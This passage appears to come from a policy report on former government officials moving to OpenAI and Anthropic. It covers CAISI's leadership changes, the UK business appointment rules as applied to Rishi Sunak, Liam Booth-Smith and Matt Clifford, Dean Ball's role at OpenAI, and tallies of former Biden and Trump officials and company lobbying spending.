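The Commerce Department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. The two accounts differ on whether Burns had properly started, and only the *Post*'s gives a reason for the department changing its mind within days.

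Burns had a real conflict of interest, because he would have been responsible for testing the models of two former employers, OpenAI and Anthropic. An adviser such as Christiano can leave such evaluations to colleagues, but a director who recused himself from everything involving those companies would miss some of the agency's most important work. The government could have handed decisions about them to a deputy, required Burns to give up any financial interest and published the terms. But if the *Post* is right, officials were worried about his association with a company in disfavor, and none of those measures would have addressed that concern.

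Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research. He resigned in July after three months, and a Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. Khanna's letter cites public reporting that the White House had abruptly removed him as well.

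Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head of CAISI, and the department said it expected to announce a permanent director in the coming weeks. By November, nearly four months later, it had not announced one. NDTV had reported in July that the agency had little role in some of the administration's biggest decisions about AI.

CAISI became less open while its top post was empty. The Associated Press found in November that it had stopped publishing its research. Khanna also asked about reports that it had removed documents on its testing agreements and that its assessments of models had been blocked. These problems may have more to do with the White House than with the empty post. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report in *The Information*, said that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to the president's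 science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics told the Associated Press that political control could soften findings the industry disliked. Others thought the agency might gain influence and money from being closer to the president.

### Public expertise and company oversight

Christiano's appointment gave OpenAI's committee some of the expertise that CAISI needs. Whether that was a good use of his expertise depends partly on what each body can do with it.

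| | CAISI | OpenAI's SSC |
|---|---|---|
| Models it covers | Those of several leading companies | OpenAI's |
| Power over a release | None under its testing agreements | Can require safeguards or a halt |
| Resources | $10 million a year | Part-time directors; no known staff of its own |
| What the public learns | Little since it stopped publishing | Little beyond Kolter's testimony |

For now, the SSC looks like the better place for a single expert who wants to prevent a disaster soon. It can stop a model, whereas CAISI can test one but may be unable to tell anyone outside government what it found. Christiano wrote that the risk of losing control is already acute, so he has good reason to prefer a body that can act now.

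The case for staying in government is stronger over a longer period. Christiano thinks that reducing the risk to an acceptable level will take domestic and international coordination, and OpenAI's committee has no authority over Anthropic, Google or anybody in China. To agree on limits, governments will need officials who can check whether companies keep to them. Each specialist who leaves makes that ability harder to rebuild, and Burns's treatment may discourage researchers at the companies from replacing them.

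Rebuilding CAISI has some support. US Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the administration in June that high-quality research by the agency's experts helps American developers and that evaluating frontier models will only become more important. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the agency more money, although a company can want a better-funded agency and still prefer that testing remain voluntary.

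Kelly's move does less to make up for what the public lost. She took her knowledge of government to a job that doesn't involve overseeing Anthropic's models, though she might well have left the institute anyway when the administration changed. In Burns's case, the government lost the benefit of a researcher who knew two leading companies from the inside, and neither company gained an overseer.

Outside assessors could make up for part of what CAISI no longer publishes. In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access," and in November OpenAI announced that staff from four AI safety and research organizations would work as "embedded assessors." Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees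 and that none could read the company's internal messages. Assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

The Foundation could give its own committee better help without waiting for that. Under the California memorandum, the Foundation can ask the company for the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides, and nearly all of that board's members also sit on the company's board.

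## Rishi Sunak, Liam Booth-Smith and Matt Clifford: British officials at Anthropic

Britain publishes official advice on the jobs its former ministers and senior officials take. When one of them joins an AI company, as the former US official Elizabeth Kelly did, outsiders can read what risks the advisers saw and what conditions they set.

Two of these letters concern people who joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, prime minister until July 2024, became a part-time senior adviser. Liam Booth-Smith, his former chief of staff at 10 Downing Street, took a full-time job in external affairs. Matt Clifford, who had written the government's plan for AI, joined in September 2026 to manage Anthropic's relations with governments. He at first planned to keep chairing a public research agency, but resigned as chair within a week.

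### The rules and the committee that applied them

The Business Appointment Rules date from 1975 and cover ministers, civil servants and special advisers, who are political appointees employed as temporary civil servants. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for ministers* sets three tests for a former minister's new job: whether it could look like a reward for past favors; whether the minister had access to competitors' secrets, unannounced policy or other sensitive information that would give the employer an unfair advantage; and whether there is any other specific reason for public concern.

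Former ministers must seek advice on any job they want to take within two years of leaving office. Cabinet ministers must normally wait three months before starting one, and a general ban on lobbying the government lasts two years. The adviser can recommend a longer wait or call a job unsuitable.

Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) gave this advice to former ministers and the most senior officials. Its advice had no basis in law, according to the Institute for Government's *Jobs after government*. If someone ignored it, ACOBA could only report the facts to Cabinet Office ministers, who decided what to do. Lord Pickles, who chaired ACOBA, called it "toothless" and told a House of Commons committee that the rules were "next to useless."

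The government closed ACOBA on October 13, 2025. Thomas-Symonds (2025), the minister responsible, told Parliament that the prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards would advise former ministers, while the Civil Service Commission would deal with senior civil servants and special advisers. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026) counts eight bodies that now share ACOBA's functions and finds no improvement.

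The one new penalty is that the government expects former ministers who seriously break the rules to repay their severance, which the Cabinet Office's *Ethics and Integrity Commission to drive up standards across the public sector* puts at three months' salary. A former minister whose new job paid double would earn that back in less than seven weeks. The Institute for Government says ministers cannot force anyone to repay without new legislation.

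In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a new standards watchdog, found that the rules still lacked meaningful sanctions. It asked the government to consider penalties for employers as well as individuals, and to publish a register of serious breaches (Allott, *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*, 2026). A company that regularly recruits former officials might care more about appearing on that register than a former minister would about losing three months' pay. The commission also warned that legally enforceable rules could deter talented people from working in government.

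### ACOBA's advice on Booth-Smith and Sunak

ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Booth-Smith appeared in June 2025. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Sunak followed in October, days before the committee closed.

ACOBA saw little risk that Anthropic was rewarding Sunak or Booth-Smith for past favors. Both attended a meeting in May 2023 with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Booth-Smith was there as an observer and said it was his only contact with Anthropic while in government. Sunak never met the company one-to-one while in office. ACOBA did note that some of his policies could have benefited Anthropic along with the rest of the industry.

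The committee was more cautious about what the two men knew. A prime minister sees sensitive material on almost every subject, and ACOBA thought it would be hard to show that everything Sunak had seen was out of date. But he had been out of office for 14 months and Booth-Smith for more than 11. A new government had since changed policy, and the Cabinet Office knew of no particular secret that would give Anthropic an unfair advantage.

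The concern about access to government was harder to dismiss. In February 2025 Anthropic had signed an agreement with the British government to explore using Claude in public services. The Cabinet Office saw a risk that Booth-Smith would use his contacts and his understanding of government contracts to help the company win more work. ACOBA concluded that people would inevitably suspect lobbying if Sunak initiated any contact with the government for Anthropic.

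It allowed both appointments on these conditions:

| Subject | Booth-Smith | Sunak |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged information, meaning unpublished official information from his time in government | Never use or disclose it | Never use or disclose it |
| Lobbying the UK government, or using contacts there to help Anthropic | Two-year ban | Two-year ban |
| Advice on bids or contracts relating to the UK government's work | Two-year ban | Two-year ban |
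| Other advice to Anthropic | For two years, none on policies he worked on at Downing Street or for clients he dealt with there | For two years, only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and only where this does not conflict with his time as prime minister |
| Contact with the UK government on Anthropic's behalf | None for two years, unless the government makes the approach | For two years, he must not initiate it |
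| Lobbying contacts he made in office in other governments and organizations, to win business | Two-year ban | No specific condition |

The last difference probably reflects the two jobs. Booth-Smith was to help Anthropic reach new organizations across Europe, whereas Sunak compared his role to an internal think tank. Even so, a former prime minister is likely to know more foreign leaders than his chief of staff, and ACOBA relied on Sunak's job remaining internal.

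The two-year periods began when the men left government, not when they joined Anthropic, so Booth-Smith worked under the temporary conditions for about a year and Sunak for about nine months. By the end of July 2026, only the ban on using privileged information remained. Parliament's own rules against paid lobbying still apply to Sunak while he sits in the House of Commons and to Booth-Smith while he sits in the House of Lords.

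Anthropic agreed to the conditions in writing and said that other staff would deal with the British government. A ban on contact is fairly easy to police, because an official who got a call from Sunak about Anthropic could report it. But if he let confidential information slip in a strategy meeting at the company, hardly anyone outside would know.

The letters also give some evidence of why the moves happened. Booth-Smith applied for an advertised job, which makes it less likely that the job was a private reward. Anthropic approached Sunak after he stepped down as leader of the opposition. He told ACOBA that his 14 years in finance and his understanding of world affairs made him a natural fit, more than his time in office did. That may be part of the explanation, but his time in office probably mattered too, because far fewer people have run a government than have worked in finance for that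 long.

Sunak promised to give his pay to a charity that he and his wife founded. This makes personal greed a less plausible motive but does not resolve the questions about access and information. Under the new system, the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules* guidance treats a job as paid even if the former minister donates the money.

As ACOBA described them, neither job involves deciding whether Anthropic releases a model. The two hires, like Kelly's, are therefore weak evidence about how Anthropic handles risk.

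### Which rules applied to Clifford

Clifford is a technology investor who advised Sunak and his successor, Keir Starmer. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists four government posts. He was Sunak's representative to the AI Safety Summit in 2023 and then joined the advisory board of the new AI Safety Institute. In 2024 he led the review that produced the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's AI strategy. In January 2025 he became Starmer's adviser on AI opportunities for a term of up to a year.

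The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described him as a "ministerial direct appointee," someone a minister chooses for a short-term role, usually without open competition. Under the UK government's *Updated desk note* (2024), which applied when he became an adviser, these appointees are normally unpaid and are not civil servants.

The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* apply according to a person's status more than their pay. They cover permanent and fixed-term civil servants, people on secondment and special advisers, but do not list direct appointees such as Clifford. He was not a minister either, so the rules that restricted Sunak and Booth-Smith seem not to have applied to his work as an adviser.

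He did have to follow the UK government's *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies June 2019* (2019). The Code tells people leaving office to follow their own organization's rules on future employment and says each body should have such rules. This works better for an agency with a board and a rulebook than for an individual adviser to the prime minister.

Clifford's terms of appointment were stricter about investments. While he was an adviser, and for ten weeks afterwards, he could not take part in any investment decisions at Entrepreneur First, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He also could not advise AI companies in which it had invested. His term was due to end on January 12, 2026, but according to The Stack he stepped down before the end of 2025. The ten weeks therefore ended by March 23, 2026, more than five months before Anthropic announced his appointment.

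His published terms contain no ban on lobbying and no waiting period before a new job, though he did have to keep government information confidential. The UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026) now includes model terms that continue this duty after the appointment ends but also set no limits on later employment.

There is a reasonable case for leniency towards such advisers, who serve briefly, often without pay, and usually have careers to return to. A two-year ban on working in their own field would put many of them off serving, but a ban on lobbying would be much less of a burden. Former ministers already face a two-year lobbying ban, during which the Cabinet Office expects them not to take in-house lobbying jobs unless the employer separates their work from the lobbying. It is hard to see how Anthropic could have done that for Clifford, whom it hired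 to deal with governments.

ACOBA was reassured about Sunak and Booth-Smith partly because the government they had served then lost an election, so their inside knowledge soon became outdated. Clifford's case also differed in this respect. He had advised a Labour government, and Labour was still in power when he joined Anthropic, though Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister.

Reforms have so far not covered people in his position. On November 17, 2026, the Civil Service Commission published a review of the rules for senior civil servants, diplomats and special advisers. Direct appointees were again left out. The Ethics and Integrity Commission mentioned unpaid advisers only to recommend that lobbyists register their communications with senior ones.

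### Anthropic's executive as chair of ARIA

In the summer of 2026, Clifford still held one public post, as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. He had chaired it since its creation in 2022. Under the Code, a serving board member who wants another job must tell the department responsible in advance and give it a chance to comment.

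The science minister, McDonald (2026), later told Parliament that officials learned of Clifford's plans on July 31. They assessed the conflict of interest and in August agreed on an arrangement that would let him stay. He would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and safeguards would stop the company from profiting from what he learned at ARIA. The department's most senior official approved the arrangement.

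On September 2, Anthropic announced that Clifford would be its managing director of international affairs. He would deal with governments outside North America and report to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, its new chief global affairs officer. Figueiredo (2026), in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*, reported that Anthropic defended the arrangement by pointing to the recusal and saying that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on procurement and on spending within programs.

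But ARIA was also an Anthropic customer. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, the agency held a commercial license with the company, as it did with other AI providers. Anthropic said Clifford took no part in the licensing discussions and could not see them, and that ARIA's executives handled them with outside lawyers.

Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI on September 4. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the new job a "global lobbying role" and the overlap a "clear conflict of interest." She asked how officials had assessed the conflict, what would protect commercially valuable information, and whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve.

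Clifford decided on September 6 to leave ARIA and announced it the next day. He said he did not want his new job to distract from the agency's work. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, asked him to stay until November 6 while the government looked for a successor. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but Clifford said nobody had asked him to resign. Both could be true, since public criticism can make a post untenable even if nobody demands a resignation.

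The government tightened the terms for the last two months. ARIA could not agree to any partnership with Anthropic, and Clifford could not use his position to help the company's fundraising or public profile. He also had to withdraw from decisions about the wider AI sector that might disproportionately benefit his employer. ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying these measures.

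The wider recusal was necessary but awkward. Suppose a research team with no link to Anthropic asks ARIA to fund a cheaper way of training AI models, which could help one of Anthropic's rivals. If Clifford takes part in the decision, he influences something that matters to his employer. But if he sits out every discussion of AI, an agency that funds a lot of AI research has to do much of its work without its chair. Paul Christiano's recusal from model evaluations at CAISI was easier to manage because he was only an adviser there.

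Recusal also can't remove what a person already knows. Tom Darling, head of the campaign group The New Contract, pointed out in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* that ARIA's chair could see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups that year. There is no evidence that Clifford misused anything he knew, and nobody has accused him of it.

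McDonald answered Onwurah on September 18, defending the safeguards and saying he had asked officials to look for ways to strengthen how the department manages conflicts. He did not say whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve. The department had believed Clifford's conflict was manageable, but he gave up the post four days after the public heard about it.

### From the AI Safety Institute to government relations

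Sunak and Clifford helped to create the AI Safety Institute, the British body that tests AI models. Sunak announced its launch, and ACOBA called him the driving force behind the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Clifford helped to build the Frontier AI Taskforce, which grew into the institute. Booth-Smith's role is less clear, though his office oversaw some AI policy.

The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Anthropic's agreement with the government that month included working with the institute to evaluate models and study security risks. Two people who helped set up the institute now work for Anthropic, whose models it studies. It is unclear whether Clifford was still on the institute's advisory board when he joined Anthropic. If he was, that was a more direct conflict of interest than ARIA's software license.

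All three know how governments make decisions, and Anthropic gave them jobs in strategy, external affairs and international relations, not in testing models or writing its safety rules. They may still care about safety, and someone who helped found the institute might persuade Anthropic to cooperate with it more closely. Outsiders could look for evidence of closer cooperation in the access Anthropic gives the institute and in how the company responds to unwelcome findings.

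Clifford justified his move more broadly, saying that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact, that people everywhere want real agency over the technology, and that Anthropic takes this seriously. Dnews' *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες* reported that he described his job as making the company a genuine partner to countries that want control over how AI develops. Anthropic described the aim more modestly, as maintaining productive relationships with governments in every region.

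Governments need to talk to AI companies, and those talks may go better if someone at the company understands how ministers and officials work. But a country that wants more control over AI will sometimes want things that hurt Anthropic, such as stricter rules or contracts for a local competitor, and Anthropic pays Clifford to represent its side in those negotiations.

Darling complains that Clifford got to know Britain's politicians and officials because he was supposed to champion its start-ups, which now have to compete with him for government contracts. Tom Brake, a former MP who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, objects that Clifford is taking inside knowledge of a sensitive policy to a private company soon after leaving government. The duty of confidentiality only partly answers Brake's objection. It forbids Clifford to repeat secrets, but no rule could make him forget which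 arguments persuade the Treasury or which officials have doubts about a policy.

OpenAI has recruited at the same level of British politics. The Next Web and Dnews both report that George Osborne, a former chancellor of the exchequer (Britain's finance minister), has joined the company. He left the Treasury in 2016, so the two-year restrictions had expired long before he joined. His knowledge of government plans was also far older than Clifford's, though his contacts may have stayed useful for longer.

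Darling wants the law to require a cooling-off period for anyone who moves from making policy to a company that the policy affects. If it covered direct appointees, it would close the gap that Clifford's case exposed. It would also have to be short enough that people with current knowledge of the industry still agreed to advise the government.

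## Dean Ball and the former Biden and Trump officials at OpenAI and Anthropic

Britain publishes advice on the jobs its former ministers take. In the United States, much of what the public knows about similar moves comes from reporters, campaigners and the people who made them.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI policy in 2025, joined OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a new team called Strategic Futures. He has explained the move at length. By August, campaigners had counted 22 former senior Biden officials at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic. Both companies have also hired people who worked for Trump.

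### From the White House to OpenAI

Ball wrote about technology policy for several think tanks, then worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from April to August 2025. On the *Biography* page of his website, he calls himself the "primary staff drafter" of the AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025. The plan, titled "Winning the AI Race," favored less federal regulation, opposed state AI laws and sought to speed up data center construction.

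Dean Ball announced his new job in June 2026. He had been thinking for months about joining an AI company when OpenAI approached him. In *That Untravell'd World* (2026), Ball wrote that he expects AI companies to shape, and sometimes make, some of the most important decisions about governing frontier AI. He therefore thinks their internal rules will matter more than most people realize, and he felt he could discuss those rules only in the abstract from outside.

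Ball gave more general reasons for choosing OpenAI. In Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, he cited the company's past breakthroughs and its talented staff. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said they would not always agree and that the company would be better for having Ball test its thinking.

OpenAI also had practical reasons to hire Ball. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company was preparing to go public and 42 state attorneys general had just opened an investigation into it. A week before Ball's announcement, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. Someone who knew how the White House made AI policy might help OpenAI avoid the same treatment.

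Ball made his independence a condition of taking the job. He can write in his newsletter, on X and in his forthcoming book without OpenAI's approval, with some agreed exceptions. Few executives have that much freedom, and outsiders can check whether he uses it. OpenAI was not taking a great risk, however, because Ball had talked extensively with its leaders and expected no stark disagreements.

In September Ball wrote that it was time to end the era of the AI "race." He argued that racing to build frontier systems made no sense because human experts could no longer give strong guarantees that the systems would not do dangerous things, or would soon be unable to. This was a striking position for the main drafter of a plan called "Winning the AI Race." But Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff the same week that OpenAI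 was open to slowing down, so Ball was not breaking with his employer. Public criticism of a law that OpenAI was lobbying for, or of a model it was about to release, would show more clearly how independent he is.

### What Strategic Futures can do

Ball's team reports to Kwon and covers catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, the effects of AI on jobs, and relations between AI companies, governments and society. It drafts proposals for legislation and, unlike an ordinary lobbying office, also works on OpenAI's internal governance.

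Ball's description of the team does not mention any authority to approve, delay or stop a release. The team can try to persuade Kwon and other executives, but they can ignore its advice. Ball expected to work closely with the preparedness team, but OpenAI reorganized that team within a month of his arrival.

The team's public work is mostly essays. Its blog, *Intelligence Age*, had three posts by the end of October and a fourth in November. The team may have done more inside the company, but outsiders would know only if OpenAI said it had changed a rule or delayed a product on the team's advice.

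### Why Ball puts concentration of power first

The team's first publication, Ball's *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), appeared on August 20 with a note that it reflected only his own views. It ranks the concentration of power as the most serious long-term risk from AI.

Ball argues that rulers have always depended on other people's cooperation. A government needs soldiers and police who follow orders, taxes on people's work to pay them, and officials to run everything else. If enough people refuse to cooperate, the government has to bargain with them. AI could remove this dependence, because machines could do the policing and paperwork while data centers produced the revenue.

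Suppose a president orders 10,000 police officers to break up a lawful protest and 4,000 refuse. The order may well fail, and the president knows this before giving it. A president with 10,000 obedient robots wouldn't have to worry about refusals. People might still vote, but ignoring them would be much less dangerous for the president.

Ball wants a balance in which nobody can dominate the rest, an idea he borrows from the American founders, who set rival institutions against one another. He does not conclude that everyone should have unrestricted access to the most powerful AI, because any malicious person could then harm thousands or millions of others.

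This theory applies to OpenAI as much as to any government. Ball writes that no single company or small group of companies should control the economy, a principle that could one day cost his employer a lot of money. He also accepts that a few serious risks require collective action but wants that action to be "as narrow and modest as possible." That principle would suit OpenAI better, since a company resisting regulation could quote it. Ball admits that some of his principles conflict, so readers will learn more from how he applies them to a particular law than from the principles themselves.

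His subject, concentration of power, also falls outside the three areas that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks. OpenAI has no threshold for it, and one would be hard to set because the danger depends on who uses a model and what institutions surround them.

In October Ball gave a lecture at Harvard, which he adapted for the blog as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). He attacked what he sees as a widespread assumption in the industry that AI will inevitably take over running companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he argued that people who believed this five or ten years ago would have predicted far more unemployment from today's systems than has occurred. That is fair evidence about the pace of change, but weaker evidence about what more capable systems will do. Ball acknowledged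 that he could be wrong.

*Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, the student magazine Harvard Salient's critique of Ball's lecture, says his remedies would restrict knowledge about AI to a few companies, presumably including OpenAI. This is the magazine's reading of where his ideas lead, and it conflicts with his written opposition to control by an oligopoly. But the tension is real, because if advanced AI is too dangerous for everyone to have, somebody has to decide who gets it, and the existing developers would be obvious candidates.

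### The case against Ball's appointment

The Revolving Door Project profiles Ball in a series called "AI Villains and the Trump Administration." It credits him with designing two of Trump's executive orders, one on faster permits for data centers and the other on exporting American AI. It also stresses his ties to conservative think tanks. One of them, the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball remains a fellow, took part in the AI working group of Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term.

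According to the profile, Ball's views match OpenAI's interests. He has repeatedly supported federal preemption, in which national law would override state AI laws, and which is one of OpenAI's main lobbying priorities. He also strongly opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for large models and made developers liable for harm. OpenAI paid a lobbying firm $107,750 that year to work on AI bills, including SB 1047.

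Ball opposed SB 1047 two years before he joined OpenAI, so his opinion did not come from working there. But OpenAI chose him from among the many people who write about AI policy, and he already agreed with the company about state laws. Hiring this way can strengthen a company's position even if nobody changes their mind.

The profile covers his relations with the government less fully. Before he joined OpenAI, the White House intervened to limit the release of Mythos, one of Anthropic's models. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Ball calling the result "informal, highly improvised" licensing. He was criticizing how an administration he had recently worked for treated a competitor of his future employer.

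### Counting the Biden officials

On August 3, 2026, the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior Biden administration officials who had gone on to work in the AI industry. Nine days later, Dardari put the total at more than 100. OpenAI had hired the most, with 22, followed by Anthropic with 14 and Meta with 9.

Researchers built the list by searching for former executive-branch staff who had gone on to work for AI companies or sit on their boards. They judged seniority from job titles and the scope of each person's work, then checked careers against professional biographies and government records. They invite corrections and hope to find more names through freedom-of-information requests.

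The group defines the industry broadly, counting chipmakers, defense contractors, lobbying groups, consulting firms and venture capital funds as well as companies that train models. OpenAI and Anthropic together employ 36 of the officials, or a little over a third. Readers of a headline about 100 officials joining "AI" could therefore overestimate how many work at the companies building the most capable systems.

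The total is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose 3,000 similar officials left the government when Biden's term ended. The 100 who joined the AI industry would then be about 3% of them. That share would look small if 10% had gone to law firms. It would look like a threefold rise if only 1% had joined AI companies after the previous administration, but the industry grew enormously in those years and hired more people from almost every background. The group did not collect the numbers needed to choose between these interpretations.

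It is also hard to say whether OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual among frontier AI companies. Dardari names Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, among the main players but gives no count for either. Google DeepMind would be hard to count separately anyway, because it is part of a much larger company whose policy staff also deal with governments about search and advertising.

The tracker's compilers want to keep people with AI industry ties out of senior posts in a future Democratic administration, so they looked for Democrats who might return to power. They accept that Trump's cuts may have pushed some career officials out of government, but argue that these people could have found work elsewhere and that their choice to help AI companies build political power is revealing. This assumes that the companies hired them to build political power, which fits some of the jobs better than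 others.

### Officials the tracker leaves out

According to 财联社's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), an October article from a Chinese financial news agency, OpenAI had hired at least three former Trump officials and Anthropic had appointed at least two that year. These counts exclude people who worked only for other administrations.

OpenAI's appointees included Thomas Lind, who had been responsible for AI policy at the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. He joined OpenAI's national security policy team to work on cybersecurity and strategic risks. In September Anthropic hired Sihao Huang to lead its strategy on computing power. Huang had led the AI team at the White House science office, where Ball also worked, and had coordinated policy on national security and semiconductors. Anthropic's other appointee was Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief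 of staff in Trump's first term, who joined its board in February.

Some officials served under more than one president. James Baker ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition, from 2015 to 2025. Defense One (2026) reported in May that he was joining Anthropic as "strategist-in-residence" to analyze how AI affects American institutions and competition with China.

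OpenAI has also recruited people with experience in state politics or at other technology companies. It created the post of vice president of global policy for Ann O'Leary, according to her former law firm Jenner & Block's notice, *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* reports that the company then appointed Jessica Schumer, Caulder Harvill-Childs and Thomas MacLellan to state-policy roles.

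Schumer, the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, covers the Northeast for OpenAI. She worked in the Obama administration and then led Amazon's public policy work in New York. Harvill-Childs, a Republican who had worked for the speaker of Georgia's House, came from Meta and covers the Southeast. MacLellan spent more than 20 years in cybersecurity and public policy and handles state policy on cyber defense. Schumer and Harvill-Childs both worked at older technology companies between government and OpenAI, so a complete list of people who moved directly from government to AI companies would not include them.

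### How many of them work on safety?

Outsiders can learn more about why a company wanted a former official from the person's new job than from the old one, so the table sorts 15 former federal officials at the two companies by their current work. Eleven served under Biden, three served under Trump, and the other is James Baker. Most of the names come from Dardari, and The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* adds three more at Anthropic.

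| Current work | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Government partnerships and contracts | Katrina Mulligan | Joel Meyer |
| Policy and legislation | Sasha Baker, Thomas Lind | Benjamin Merkel |
| Strategy and long-term analysis | Dean Ball | James Baker, Sihao Huang |
| Beneficial uses of AI | None named | Elizabeth Kelly |
| Not described in detail | Morgan Dwyer, Benjamin Schwartz | Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra, Benjamin Della Rocca, Kristine Lee |

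None of the nine people whose jobs are described mainly tests models or decides whether to release them. Only Ball and Lind do work that partly concerns safety. Ball's team covers catastrophic risk, and Lind works on cybersecurity, though on a policy team.

If all six of the others turned out to work on safety, the total would be eight of 15, but given their backgrounds it is probably much nearer two. Dwyer and Schwartz came from the Commerce Department office that subsidizes chip factories. Chhabra, Della Rocca and Lee worked at the National Security Council, and Dardari includes them among hires who know about national security and AI infrastructure. Buchanan, who worked on AI policy in the White House, is an adviser.

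The sample is small, though, and skewed, because Dardari chose examples that illustrate how companies gain influence. A former official who tests models for biological risks would be less likely to appear. Even so, one of Dardari's three examples at Meta works on a form of safety. Steven Schram, formerly of the State Department, manages the company's child safety project.

The answer also depends on whether protecting models from theft, which many former security officials do, counts as safety work. Constantin reports that OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security in 2025. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Safety frameworks require companies to protect dangerous models from theft, so these hires help companies meet their commitments. They seem to have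 little to do with lobbying.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

According to Dardari, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million. Over the same period, Anthropic paid outside lobbying firms $1.54 million and OpenAI paid $660,000. A company's own lobbying report usually includes these payments, so adding them to its total would likely count them twice.

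The two companies' own totals come to $5.75 million for six months. That is small for companies of their size, but it is more than the entire budget of CAISI, the government body that checks their models, which was about $5 million over the same period.

Anthropic spent 59% more than OpenAI on federal lobbying but had hired fewer Biden officials, so the number of former officials a company hires is a poor measure of how hard it is trying to influence the government. Lobbying spending and hiring counts also leave out political donations. Anthropic gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association in May, and OpenAI executives founded and funded Leading the Future, a political group that supports AI-friendly candidates from both parties.

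### Are the companies responding to government power?

The companies may be hiring former officials because the government has gained so much power over them. Michelle Nie Duncan, a fellow at the think tank Center for a New American Security, told Cailian Press (财联社) that the Trump administration can hurt or help AI companies through federal purchasing, supply-chain designations and export controls, and is willing to do so. She thinks the other companies learned from Anthropic's experience that good relations with the White House are worth having.

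After a dispute over military uses of Claude, the defense secretary labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. In June the administration temporarily banned the company from selling its two best models to foreigners (Business Standard, *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*). By July, officials were deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). In September an appeals court upheld the supply-chain label.

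The way officials use this power makes inside knowledge especially valuable. In August the leading companies agreed to a voluntary system for government review of their models, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration did not plan to publish it. Any good lawyer can study public rules, but when officials keep the rules secret or improvise them, a company gains more from employing someone who knows how those officials think and which of them decides.

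The explanation fits several hires made under pressure well. The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job* suggests that Anthropic's hiring of Harrison Fields, a former Trump aide, may have helped improve the company's relations with the administration in April. The explanation also fits OpenAI's new state-policy staff, since many states are writing AI laws and OpenAI has already influenced the laws in California and New York.

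A wish to please Trump is less likely to explain the hiring of former Biden officials. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic's recruitment of several former Biden staff annoyed Trump administration officials who worked on AI. The company may have been preparing for a future Democratic president, as the Revolving Door Project suspects the whole industry of doing, or it may have valued the recruits' knowledge of chips and national security.

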